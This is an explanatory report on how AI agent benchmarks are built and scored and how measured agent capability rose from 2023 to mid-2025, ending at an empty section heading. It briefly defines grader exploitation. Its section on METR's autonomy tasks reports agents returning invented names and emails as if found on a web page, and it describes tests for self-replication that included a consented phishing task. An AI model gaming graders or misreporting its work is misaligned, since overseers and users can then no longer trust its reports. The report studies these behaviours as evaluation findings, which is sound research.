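# How the measured capability of AI agents changed from 2023 to 2026

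## How AI agents are tested

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools and reading their results. A language model alone only produces text, but with tools it can also search a website, change files in a software project or issue a refund, so testers have to check whether it completed the task. They usually use a task suite, or benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Agents' scores on these suites rose steeply between 2023 and 2026 but also became harder to interpret. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported both trends for skills that matter to AI research.

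University groups publish many of the task suites, and AI companies run them on their own models and announce the scores. Independent evaluators, such as METR, also run tests. METR, the nonprofit behind the study just mentioned, began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center.

### One run, step by step

A model cannot act without software around it. This software, called the scaffold (or harness), gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The scaffold sends the model the instruction, and the model replies with a message or a tool call, a structured request such as "fetch the details of this order". The scaffold carries out the call, adds the result to the record of everything so far, and sends the record back to the model. The loop repeats until the task ends or the agent hits a limit.

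A recorded run from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) shows how the loop works. *τ-bench* tests agents on customer-service tasks for an online shop and an airline. The agent gets a policy document and tools that read or change a database. A second language model plays the customer from a script that the agent cannot see. The agent can take at most 30 actions per run.

In this task, the customer wants to swap a mechanical keyboard for one with clicky switches and a smart thermostat for one that works with Google Home. The shop allows only one exchange per order, so the agent has to list every item to be exchanged before it calls the exchange tool. The agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, asks for an email address. The customer declines but gives a name and postcode, which the agent uses to look up the customer number. The agent fetches the order, then the list of keyboards, and explains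 that no full-size clicky model with coloured lighting is in stock. The customer accepts one without a backlight and confirms.

The agent then mistakenly calls the exchange tool for the keyboard alone, although the customer had opened by asking for "a couple of exchanges". The call changes the order's status from "delivered" to "exchange requested". When the customer brings up the thermostat, the agent finds a suitable one, gets a second confirmation and calls the tool again. The tool returns an error because it accepts only delivered orders, and the agent passes the case to a human colleague.

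When the run ends, a grader, which can be a program or a person, decides whether the agent completed the task. Here the grader is a program that compares the final database with the one that a correct exchange of both items would have produced. The two differ, so the run scores zero, with no credit for the keyboard. The tone of the conversation does not affect the score. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the run succeeds only if the reservation exists.

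### Graders and what they miss

Programming tasks are usually graded with hidden software tests. SWE-bench Verified, probably the best-known suite, consists of 500 problems that users or developers reported in twelve open-source Python projects. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the agent receives the project's code and a description of the problem, then changes the code, and the grader runs the tests. The agent passes if the tests that used to fail now succeed and nothing else breaks.

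Such tests check only what their writers thought of. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, cite an analysis in which agents could pass 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without a correct fix. Tests can also be too strict or check for something the problem description never mentions. Of the 85 problems that none of the five leading entries had solved, Epoch AI examined 40 by hand and judged 14 invalid because of unclear descriptions or overly restrictive tests. These flaws probably shift any score on this suite by a few points, up or down.

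Many other suites check the final state of a system, as τ-bench does, or compare a written answer with a stored one. These checks are quick and let the agent choose its own route, but they can miss rules broken along the way. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could process a customer's return without asking for the confirmation that the policy requires, and still pass. The airline tasks have a worse flaw, because some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-changeable ticket. The correct final state is then an unchanged database. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent that returns nothing scores 38% on the airline tasks, above the 35% of the GPT-4o agent.

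Comparing an agent's answers with expected ones can also fail good work. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a set of tasks on reproducing published research, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed the grading and some ambiguous tasks and switched to a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%.

Work such as a research report or a piece of advice has no single correct end state, so a person or another language model has to judge it, with the model following written criteria. Testers check other graders against human experts, but experts are slow and expensive, and they can disagree about whether a report is thorough. A model can judge thousands of runs, but it may judge the same work differently each time. Zhu and colleagues therefore ask benchmark builders for evidence that a model judge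 is accurate, agrees with itself and with people, and is not swayed by text written to influence it. With any kind of grader, an agent may also pass by exploiting a flaw in the test, which is called grader exploitation.

### Reading a success rate

The success rate is the share of attempts or tasks that the grader marks as completed. It treats all failures alike. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) points out that on a test of web tasks, an agent that declines to answer and an agent that leaks a user's credit card details both get zero.

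A success rate of 60% also means little without knowing how hard the tasks are for people. A human baseline measures this by the success rate or completion time of people who attempt the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of its tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. For each task, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. It uses these means to compute an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed at a given rate. The professionals start each task unfamiliar with the work, as a new hire or freelancer would, so METR thinks their times probably overstate how long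 an expert who already knew the work would need.

As agents improve, a test suite can become saturated, meaning that the best agents score so high that the suite no longer separates them. This can happen well below 100%, because some tasks are usually broken. Anthropic considered SWE-bench Verified close to saturation once leading models passed 80%, and warned that near the top, a large gain in ability produces only a small gain in score. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a suite of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, removed saturated tasks in version 4.0.

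The other is contamination, the presence of a suite's tasks or answers in a model's training data. A model that has seen a solution may recall it, and the score then overstates how well the agent would do on an unfamiliar problem. This is a constant risk for suites that draw on public code, since the original fix is usually public too. METR keeps some tasks private, and for these it uses only hosting companies that retain no data. Leaks can also come from the scaffold. Kapoor and colleagues discarded all results from one τ-bench scaffold after finding that its prompt contained examples from the benchmark.

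### Model, scaffold and budget

An agent's benchmark score reflects both the model and its scaffold, the software that lets the model act as an agent, though news reports tend to attach the score to the model alone, as in "GPT-5 scores 65%". Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15.

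The effect can be larger, and it can change which model looks better. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified with two scaffolds, a minimal one of their own and a richer one called R2E-Gym. With R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks and Mistral's Devstral-2 solved 34.9%. With the minimal scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% and Devstral-2 solved 63.5%. DeepSWE-preview had trained with R2E-Gym, which may explain part of the pattern. Testers who want to compare models therefore often use the same scaffold for all of them, while those who want to know the most a model can do look for the scaffold that suits it best.

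The remaining part of a test is the budget, which covers the steps, time, money, computing power and tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) that an agent may use. METR, for example, limits tokens and time, then checks whether the agent had enough tokens to perform at its best. Hardware also affects scores. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports a difference of 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the best- and worst-resourced setups.

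Spending more on a test run does not reliably raise an agent's score. In tests by Kapoor and colleagues, raising a model's reasoning effort left accuracy the same or lower in 21 of 36 comparisons. On one suite of website tasks, GPT-5 with one scaffold cost $171 to run, while Claude Sonnet 4 with another cost $1,577, about nine times as much. Their success rates differed by two percentage points. A ranking based only on scores would not show the difference in cost.

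### Repeated runs and sampling error

An agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, because language models generate text partly at random and tools and websites do not always respond the same way. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their combinations ten times without changing anything, and the highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Runs usually diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and small differences then grew into different strategies. Setting the models' randomness to zero did not remove the variation. An announced improvement of two or three points from a single run may therefore be due to chance.

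Two measures describe what happens over several tries. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. Take an agent that succeeds on 60% of runs, and try it three times:

- It fails all three with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, so it succeeds at least once 94% of the time.
- It succeeds on all three with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, or 22% of the time.

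The figure that matters depends on the job. A programmer who can check several proposed fixes needs only one that works, whereas a shop needs its agent to handle the same request correctly every time.

The arithmetic assumes that the runs are independent and that every task gives the agent the same 60% chance. Real suites mix easy and hard tasks, which pulls the two figures closer together. DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym had an average success rate of 34.4%. Bjarnason and colleagues found that it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five tries and 15.5% on all five. If every task had given it the same 34.4% chance, those figures would have been 88% and under 1%. The agent solved some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. METR describes a similar mixture for a GPT-5 agent on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third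 of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Even a perfectly repeatable agent would have an uncertain score, because a suite contains only some of the tasks that it could have contained. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random sample from a much larger pool and applies the textbook formula. For a success rate p on n independent tasks, with one run each, the standard error is

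√(p × (1 − p) / n).

For a score of 50% on 100 tasks, the standard error is √(0.25 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, so the score is compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 60%. With 500 tasks, the standard error falls to 2.2 points.

Running each task several times reduces the standard error, but only up to a limit. Miller considers a case where the chance of success varies evenly across tasks, from 0% to 100%. In the example of 100 tasks, six runs per task (the number METR uses) would then reduce the standard error from 5 points to 3.3, and no number of runs would bring it below 2.9. The remaining error comes from the choice of tasks, and only adding more tasks can reduce it.

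The difference between two agents' scores reflects the uncertainty in both. If each agent scores around 50% on a separate set of 100 tasks, the difference has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. If both attempt the same 100 tasks, the standard error is usually smaller, because tasks that are hard for one agent tend to be hard for the other. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, it is 5 points.

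Similar tasks, by contrast, widen the margin of error. Ten questions about one text provide less information than ten questions about ten texts, and on one reading test Miller found that the proper standard error was three times the naive one. The 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified come from only twelve projects, so its true margin of error may well be wider than 2.2 points.

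## The first task suites of 2023 and their low scores

Researchers published the first broad task suites for language-model agents in the second half of 2023. In August, *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 models in eight environments, including a computer terminal, a card game and a simulated household. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) followed in October with 2,294 software problems, which later became the basis for SWE-bench Verified. In November, *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) introduced 466 questions for a general assistant. In December, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) reported on 12 tasks from ARC Evals, by then renamed METR.

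| Suite | Size | Grader | Best result | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench | 1,091 test problems in 8 environments | Automatic checks that differ by environment | GPT-4, from 16.6% (riddles) to 78% (household tasks) | None beside the models' scores |
| SWE-bench | 2,294 problems | Hidden software tests | Claude 2, 1.96% | None, but developers had fixed every problem |
| GAIA | 466 questions | Near-exact match with a stored answer | GPT-4 with plugins, about 15% | 92% |
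| ARC Evals tasks | 12 tasks | People | 4 tasks completed | None |

### The tasks

In AgentBench, agents type commands on a Linux machine, query a database, look up facts in a knowledge graph (a store of linked facts), play cards, solve riddles, shop in a simulated web store and browse websites. They also read text descriptions of rooms and do household chores in them, such as putting a pan on the dining table. Only the terminal, database and household scores are ordinary success rates. The web-browsing score is the share of individual steps the agent got right, and the riddle score is the share of a hidden story it uncovered.

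Liu and colleagues combined these different measures by dividing each model's score in an environment by the average for all the models, then taking the mean over the eight environments. GPT-4's overall score of 4.01 therefore means that it did about four times as well as the average model, but does not measure how many tasks it finished.

Mialon and colleagues wrote questions that are simple but tedious for people, while many other benchmark builders were looking for questions that people find ever harder. One of the easiest questions is how many patients enrolled in a certain clinical trial on acne, according to a US government health website. Its writer needed eight minutes and eight steps, nearly all searching and clicking, to find the answer, 90. One of the hardest starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts. The agent has to identify the one who appears smaller, find the other members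 of that astronaut's training group, and work out which of them spent the least time in space. People took an average of about 7 minutes per question at the easiest of the three levels and 18 at the hardest.

Mialon and colleagues measured the 92% human score while checking the questions. Two new people answered each of 623 draft questions, and the score is the share of their answers to valid questions that were correct. A question was valid only if at least one of the two agreed with its author, so the human score on every valid question was at least 50%. This probably raises the overall human score a little, but it cannot explain the 77-point gap between people and GPT-4.

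Kinniment and colleagues used the ARC Evals tasks to find out how close agents were to "autonomous replication and adaptation", which meant earning money, using it to buy computing power, installing copies of themselves on new machines, and changing course when a plan fails. They chose tasks they considered easier than this. The simplest was finding a password in a computer's files, and one of the hardest was obtaining a real student's university login with a phishing email. The student had consented, and the researchers intercepted the emails and played the student's part. Four agents, three running on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, each tried every task once. A person marked each run as complete, partly complete or not complete.

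### One SWE-bench problem, from report to hidden tests

Jimenez and colleagues built SWE-bench from pull requests, sets of code changes that developers submit to a project. They collected about 93,000 from twelve Python projects and kept the roughly 11,400 that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and dropped cases where the software failed to install or no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 problems, 850 of them from Django, a framework for building websites. On average, the issue text has 195 words, the project has 438,000 lines of code, and the developers' fix adds or removes 33 lines.

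One problem comes from Astropy, a Python library for astronomers. A user reports that Astropy crashes on a data file containing the line "read serr 1 2", because it expects the command in capitals. The software the format was made for accepts both upper and lower case. The user explains how to reproduce the crash and asks the developers to drop the requirement.

Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 the issue text and the file that needed changing, and asked for a patch, a short file that lists the lines to remove and add. Claude 2 found the line that defines what a command looks like and changed its capital letters to lowercase. The new pattern matched the user's file but no longer matched files written in capitals, which had worked before.

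The grader applied the patch and ran nine hidden tests, one for the fix and eight for behaviour that already worked. The patch failed the test for the fix and broke existing behaviour, so it scored zero. The developers' fix changed two lines. It made the pattern ignore case and let a lower-case "no" stand for a missing value, though the issue does not mention the latter change.

A programmer would probably have caught Claude 2's mistake by running the project's own tests, but Claude 2 had no means of running anything.

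### A single answer over retrieved files

The first SWE-bench scores came from models that had no tools and no loop in which to act, so they are not agent scores in the usual sense. A keyword search picked files that resembled the issue text and put as many as would fit into the prompt. The model then had one attempt to write a patch.

The search often missed the files that the developers had changed. At 13,000 tokens, the smallest of three prompt sizes, the prompts for about 65% of the problems contained none of them. Claude 2 still got its best score, 1.96%, at that size. Larger prompts included the right files more often, but Claude 2's score fell to 1.22% at 50,000 tokens. Jimenez and colleagues concluded that models struggled to find the relevant lines among so much unrelated code.

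SWE-bench also reports how Claude 2 did when it didn't have to search for the relevant code. Given exactly the files that the developers had edited, it solved 4.8% of the problems. When those files were cut down to the edited lines and the 15 lines on either side, it solved 5.9%. Having to search had therefore reduced Claude 2's score by more than half, but even when shown where to edit, it failed on 94% of the problems.

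Many patches never reached the tests because they could not be applied to the code. With keyword search, only 43% of Claude 2's patches could be applied, even after an automatic repair step. The figure was 15% for GPT-4, which Jimenez and colleagues ran on a quarter of the problems to save money. When they gave Claude 2 the right files and asked it to write out whole files instead of patches, its score dropped from 4.8% to 2.2%, so the patch format was not the main obstacle.

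Jimenez and colleagues also sorted 1,078 of Claude 2's patches that applied, from the runs with the right files. Of these, 110 solved the problem. Another 471 passed none of the tests for the fix but broke nothing else, and 436 passed none of them and also broke something. The remaining 61 fixed at least part of the problem but failed at least one test. Jimenez and colleagues suggested letting models see such results and revise their patches.

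### How the agents failed

Kinniment and colleagues recorded the reason for each failed run, and loops were among the most common. One of the four agents ended more than half of its uncompleted tasks repeating much the same commands. The same agent created a Bitcoin wallet, then got stuck in a loop trying to reach the wallet's credentials. In AgentBench, agents hit the turn limit or kept repeating themselves in 68% of all runs on the knowledge graph and 82.5% on the riddles.

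Invalid commands were as common in other environments. Across all models, 64% of household runs ended because the agent chose an action the environment did not allow, and 53% of database runs ended because the agent replied in the wrong format.

Agents also lost information that they needed. In the phishing task, one agent asked a second copy of itself to research the target but did not mention the target's university. The copy researched a different person with the same name, and the first agent wrote its email around that person's interests. The AgentBench scaffold made such losses more likely. A typical household task took 35 turns, but the scaffold kept only about 3,500 tokens of the conversation and replaced earlier messages with a note that it had left them out.

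Some agents reported work they had not done. One agent was asked to find two new employees of a company. It browsed OpenAI's website and returned two names with email addresses, none of which appeared on the page. Another described the steps of the phishing attack without carrying them out.

Agents also misread errors. The Claude agent wrote a script to make a phone call, got an error, and concluded that its account details were invalid instead of checking the script. Two of the other agents completed the same task. The Claude agent also had to ensure that its own scaffold would restart after a crash. While testing its solution, it issued a command that would have shut the scaffold down if the real one had been running on that machine.

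### Which scores were near zero

The first SWE-bench scores were near zero, as were the results on the harder autonomy tasks. Eight of the twelve autonomy tasks were not completed by any of the four agents. On the other four tasks, every agent found a password, two made a phone call, two found a figure on Wikipedia, and one listed the day's most-read BBC articles. In total, the agents completed 9 of 48 runs and partly completed 3 more.

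On GAIA, GPT-4 with plugins correctly answered 30% of the easiest questions, 10% of the middle level and none of the hardest. Scores were also low on WebArena, a suite of tasks on working copies of websites. *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the best result there was 10.59%, by a GPT-4 agent.

AgentBench was an exception to the low scores. GPT-4 completed 78% of its household tasks and 42% of its terminal tasks, and scored 74.5% in its card game. The household figure comes from only 50 tasks, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%.

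A likely explanation for these differences is whether the agent is told which actions it can take. The household environment offers a fixed set of actions at each turn, so the agent only has to choose well among them, while on SWE-bench or in the phishing task it has to work out for itself what it could do. The number of steps does not explain the differences, since a household task took about 35 turns and a database task about 5, yet GPT-4 completed only 32% of the database tasks.

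### Weak models, thin scaffolds and strict graders

AgentBench gives the clearest evidence of how much the model mattered, because all 27 models used the same basic set-up. GPT-4 completed 78% of the household tasks, GPT-3.5 16% and the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 only 2%. Most of the low scores in AgentBench therefore reflect weak models. A stronger model also helped on SWE-bench, but only slightly in absolute terms. Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model that Jimenez and colleagues later added to their results, solved 3.8% of the problems with keyword search, about twice Claude 2's score.

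The effect of scaffolds and tools is clearest in GAIA, which tested GPT-4 in several set-ups. Averaged over the three levels, GPT-4 correctly answered about 4% of the questions alone and about 15% with plugins. However, Mialon and colleagues chose the plugins by hand for each question, and describe the result as an estimate of what GPT-4 could do if it picked its own tools reliably. AutoGPT, a popular scaffold that let GPT-4 choose its own tools, reached only about 5%. Tools helped, but the scaffolds of 2023 were poor at letting a model use them without a person's guidance.

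The released version of GPT-4 completed a few more autonomy tasks than an early version that OpenAI had trained less for helpfulness and harmlessness. Kinniment and colleagues treat this as a possible sign that general training improves agents. However, the early version also had to use a shorter prompt, which may explain some of the difference.

Strict grading probably explains the least about the low scores, though it did lower some of them. Agents could not retry after a formatting mistake in the AgentBench database task, and *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) lists overly specific tests and vague issue texts among the reasons for creating SWE-bench Verified. But over half of Claude 2's patches failed to apply, so no tests ran on them, and most of the patches that did apply fixed nothing. Mialon and colleagues found that models at GPT-4's level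 followed GAIA's answer format easily, so near-exact matching should have had little effect on their scores. Human graders could give partial credit on the autonomy tasks, and the agents still failed most of those tasks.

### What researchers concluded at the time

Liu and colleagues judged that even GPT-4 was not yet a practically usable agent, except on household tasks. They blamed poor long-term reasoning, decision-making and instruction following. They also stressed the gap between commercial models, which averaged 2.15 on their overall score, and models that anyone could download, which averaged 0.51. Downloadable models later became stronger agents, as Devstral-2's score on SWE-bench Verified shows.

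Kinniment and colleagues concluded that their agents were far from being able to replicate on their own, but they did not extend this conclusion to the next generation. They argued that better scaffolds, further training or larger models could each change the result, and they knew of no evidence that scores on such tasks would rise smoothly enough to give warning. The low scores measured particular agents built with moderate effort, not the limits of the underlying models. The researchers' caution held up better than a forecast based on the scores alone would have.

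Jimenez and colleagues' advice to try agents and tools also proved sound. By the time leading models passed 80% on SWE-bench Verified, testers were running them in scaffolds that let the models explore and run the code. The rise from 2% to 80% overstates the progress somewhat, because the 80% comes from a later set of problems that leaves out many of the unfair ones.

When given the right files, Claude 2 did about as well on problems from 2023 (4.2%) as on older ones (4.9%). Jimenez and colleagues took this and similar results for other models as a promising sign that models were unlikely to succeed by recalling a newer version of the code. But only 244 problems dated from 2023, so that score has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, and a modest benefit from memory could have gone unnoticed. The comparison is also weak evidence about later models, which trained on newer code and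 could solve far more of the problems.

Mialon and colleagues expected agents to have room to improve on GAIA for "the coming months and perhaps years", and thought solving it would be a milestone for AI. By 2025, the best agent that Kapoor and colleagues tested correctly answered 64.8% of GAIA's public questions. Mialon and colleagues had also warned that any fixed set of questions would become less useful as answers leaked into training data and web pages disappeared. They called such suites "broken benchmarks in the making" and proposed replacing some of GAIA's questions every year.

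## Software repair scores from 2024 to mid-2025

The best reported score on SWE-bench rose from 2% in October 2023 to more than 72% in May 2025. Better models and better scaffolds both contributed, but the test also changed. Developers reported scores on three sets of problems: the full set of 2,294, a set of 300 called SWE-bench Lite, which costs less to run, and a set of 500 called SWE-bench Verified.

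| Date | Model | Scaffold | Problems | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2 | None (keyword search, one answer) | Full set | 1.96% |
| March 2024 | Not disclosed | Devin | 570 from the full set | 13.86% |
| May 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | SWE-agent | Full set | 12.47% |
| May 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | SWE-agent | Lite | 18.0% |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | Agentless | Verified | 33.2% |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Two tools | Verified | 49% |
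| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Two tools and a planning tool | Verified | 62.3% |
| April 2025 | o3 | No custom scaffold | 477 from Verified | 69.1% |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Two tools | Verified | 72.7% |

### Devin and SWE-agent

The first large jump came when developers let models explore a project and run its code. In March 2024, the start-up Cognition announced Devin, an agent for software development. According to Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024), Devin solved 79 of 570 problems picked at random from the full set, with up to 45 minutes for each. Unlike Claude 2 in 2023, Devin could notice its mistakes by running tests. On one problem, it followed an incorrect suggestion in the user's report, ran the tests, saw the errors and corrected its code.

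Cognition did not say which model Devin ran on, so its score does not show how much of the gain came from the scaffold. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) measured the scaffold's effect more directly by testing the same model, GPT-4 Turbo, in several set-ups. On Lite, it solved 2.7% of the problems with keyword search and a single answer, 11.0% when it could type commands into an ordinary Linux shell, and 18.0% with SWE-agent, a scaffold with commands designed for language models. The ability to act therefore added about 8 percentage points, and the better interface another 7.

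SWE-agent offers a few commands for searching, viewing and editing files. Its file viewer shows 100 numbered lines at a time, and a single command replaces a range of lines and displays the result. A syntax checker rejects edits that would introduce syntax errors. To keep the prompt short, SWE-agent also shortens all but the last five command outputs to one line each.

Yang and colleagues then changed one part at a time. Without the editing command, the score on Lite fell from 18.0% to 10.3%, and without the syntax checker it fell to 15.0%. Showing whole files instead of 100 lines lowered it to 12.7%. They also tried a search tool that shows one match at a time, like those in text editors for people. The agent tended to page through every match until it ran out of money or space in its prompt, and it scored 12.0%, compared with 15.7% with no special search tool. With 300 problems, each score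 has a standard error of about 2 points, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

The choice of scaffold also changed which model scored higher. On the full set with keyword search, Claude 3 Opus scored 3.8% and GPT-4 Turbo 1.3%. With SWE-agent, which Yang and colleagues had developed using GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo scored 12.5% and Claude 3 Opus 10.5%.

### Agentless

Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, questioned whether a model needed to choose its own steps at all. Their scaffold, also called Agentless, takes the model through a fixed procedure:

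1. The model picks suspicious files from an outline of the project, then narrows the search to functions and lines. A separate text search suggests further files.
2. The model writes 40 candidate patches.
3. The model writes tests that try to reproduce the reported problem. The scaffold runs them, along with the project's existing tests, and discards the patches that do worse. It submits the patch that occurs most often among the rest.

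With GPT-4o, Agentless solved 32.0% of SWE-bench Lite at an average cost of $0.70 per problem. SWE-agent with the same model solved 18.3% at $2.53. Some of this advantage probably comes from Agentless choosing among 40 candidate patches, since SWE-agent submits only one attempt. Even so, the result suggests the models of 2024 were not yet good at directing their own work.

Models were also not good at checking fixes. GPT-4o wrote tests that appeared to reproduce the problem in 213 of the 300 cases, but only 94 of those tests passed when run on the developers' own fix. Agentless could fall back on the project's existing tests when no patch passed the generated test.

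### How OpenAI selected the 500 problems

By this time, developers had noticed that some SWE-bench problems were close to impossible. When Cognition showed Devin the hidden tests, its success rate rose to 23% on a sample of 100 problems. One of the newly solved problems required an error message whose exact wording an agent could not have guessed. Xia and colleagues found that 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite lacked critical information, while another 4.3% had the exact fix in the description.

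OpenAI used SWE-bench to track whether its models were becoming capable of risky autonomous work, so it did not want the test to underestimate them. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example of how it could, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn. A user reports that a function ignores one of its settings. An agent that made the setting work would fail, because the hidden test requires a warning that the setting is out of date, in wording that the developers agreed on in a discussion the agent cannot see.

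OpenAI hired 93 developers experienced in Python to screen 1,699 randomly chosen problems. Three developers separately rated each problem from 0 to 3 on how vague its description was and on how likely its tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI dropped a problem if any developer gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale or reported another serious flaw.

At least one developer objected to the description in 38.3% of problems and to the tests in 61.1%. In total, OpenAI dropped 68.3% of the problems, which left about 540, and acknowledged that this probably removed some fair ones. It then selected 500 of the remaining problems, keeping as many of the longest tasks as possible and choosing the rest at random.

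GPT-4o with the Agentless scaffold scored 16% on the full set and 33.2% on the Verified set, so the screening alone doubled the score. OpenAI found that scores rose within each level of difficulty, as rated by developers, so the increase did not come only from removing hard problems. This supports OpenAI's view that the full set underestimated agents' ability.

If the 500 problems are typical of those that passed the screening, GPT-4o must have solved roughly 8% of the dropped problems to score 16% overall. Many of the dropped problems were therefore unfair or unusually hard, but some were solvable.

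### How long the tasks take people

The developers also estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to choose and write each fix. They put 196 of the 500 problems at under 15 minutes, 259 at 15 minutes to an hour, and 45 at more than an hour. By these estimates, 91% of the Verified problems would take less than an hour, compared with 77.8% of the full set.

The size of the developers' fixes fits these estimates. Brand and Denain (2025) report in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that fixes changed an average of 5 lines for the shortest group of tasks, 14 for the middle group and 50 for tasks of one to four hours. They also cite an Amazon analysis that classified 87% of the problems as bug fixes. Nearly half of the problems come from Django. A high score mainly shows that an agent can make small repairs to well-known Python projects.

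The estimates may be too low for people new to a project. METR had engineers fix four of the problems rated at under 15 minutes, and the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four problems are too small a sample for correcting the estimates, and Brand and Denain point out that nobody reported how well the engineers knew the code.

### Why the three sets do not form one line

GPT-4o with Agentless scored 16% on the full SWE-bench set, 32% on Lite and 33.2% on Verified. On the full set, it was only about 4 points ahead of SWE-agent, which scored 12.5%. Comparing SWE-agent's full-set score with Agentless's Verified score would make the gain look like more than 20 points.

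No fixed factor converts scores from one set to another, so two agents can be compared safely only on the same problems. GPT-4o with Agentless scored twice as high on Lite as on the full set, while GPT-4 Turbo with SWE-agent scored less than 50% higher. Lite was designed as an easier test made up of self-contained bug fixes, whereas OpenAI created Verified to try to exclude problems that no agent could reasonably solve.

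Even scores labelled "Verified" do not always cover all 500 problems. When OpenAI (2025) tested its o3 model, it left out 23 problems that would not run on its systems. The technology site Beebom gives o3's score as 69.1%, or about 330 of the remaining 477 problems. On the full 500, o3 would have scored between 66% and 71%, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved.

### Two tools and stronger models

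In October 2024, Anthropic tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a scaffold with only two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and editing files. The model chose its own steps and continued until it either ended the task itself or filled its 200,000-token context window. It solved 49% of the SWE-bench Verified problems, up from the previous best of 45%.

Anthropic had still put a lot of work into the two tools. The editing tool replaces text only if it occurs exactly once in the file, and otherwise returns an error message so that the model can try again. It also requires full file paths, because models sometimes gave paths relative to the wrong folder.

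*Raising the bar on SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that the older models Claude 3 Opus and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 22% and 33%, respectively, in the same scaffold. Anthropic noticed that the upgraded model corrected itself more often and tried different solutions, while older models tended to repeat the same mistake. Repeating mistakes had also ended many agent runs in 2023.

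The next gains came from reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI trained o3 to decide when and how to use tools, and tested it on SWE-bench without a special scaffold. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* reports 72.5% for Claude Opus 4 and 72.7% for Claude Sonnet 4, using the same two tools as in October. Both models could reason at length, but Anthropic turned that mode off for these runs, so longer reasoning does not explain their scores.

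### How much came from the scaffold

Anthropic's results give the best estimate of the models' contribution. With the same two tools, the score rose by about 50 points from Claude 3 Opus (March 2024) to Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025). Some of this gain may reflect memorization, since the newer models had probably been trained on more of the projects' public code. Anthropic had also designed the tools around the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which may have put the older models at a disadvantage.

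The best evidence for the scaffold's contribution comes from GPT-4. OpenAI noted that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite ranged from 2.7% with an early keyword-search scaffold to 28.3% with CodeR, a later one. Most of the progress up to mid-2024 therefore probably came from better scaffolds, and most of it after that from better models.

Scaffolds still affected scores in 2025. Brand and Denain report that a custom scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 62.3% to 70.2%. Anthropic raised Claude Sonnet 4's score from 72.7% to 80.2% by running several attempts, discarding patches that broke existing tests and using another model to choose among the rest. The gap was larger for R1-0528, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It scored 33% with Epoch AI's tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with Agentless.

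After mid-2024, scores rose by tens of points in nearly the same scaffold, which does not fit Brand and Denain's conclusion that the scaffold matters as much as the model. Their conclusion is still a reasonable warning for anyone comparing two scores from the same month. The effects of the scaffold and the model are also hard to separate completely. GPT-4 Turbo needed special commands to work well in a large project, while later models, which developers had trained to use tools, managed with a shell and a simple editor. The default ranking on the SWE-bench website now compares models by running them all in the same minimal scaffold.

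### SWE-Lancer

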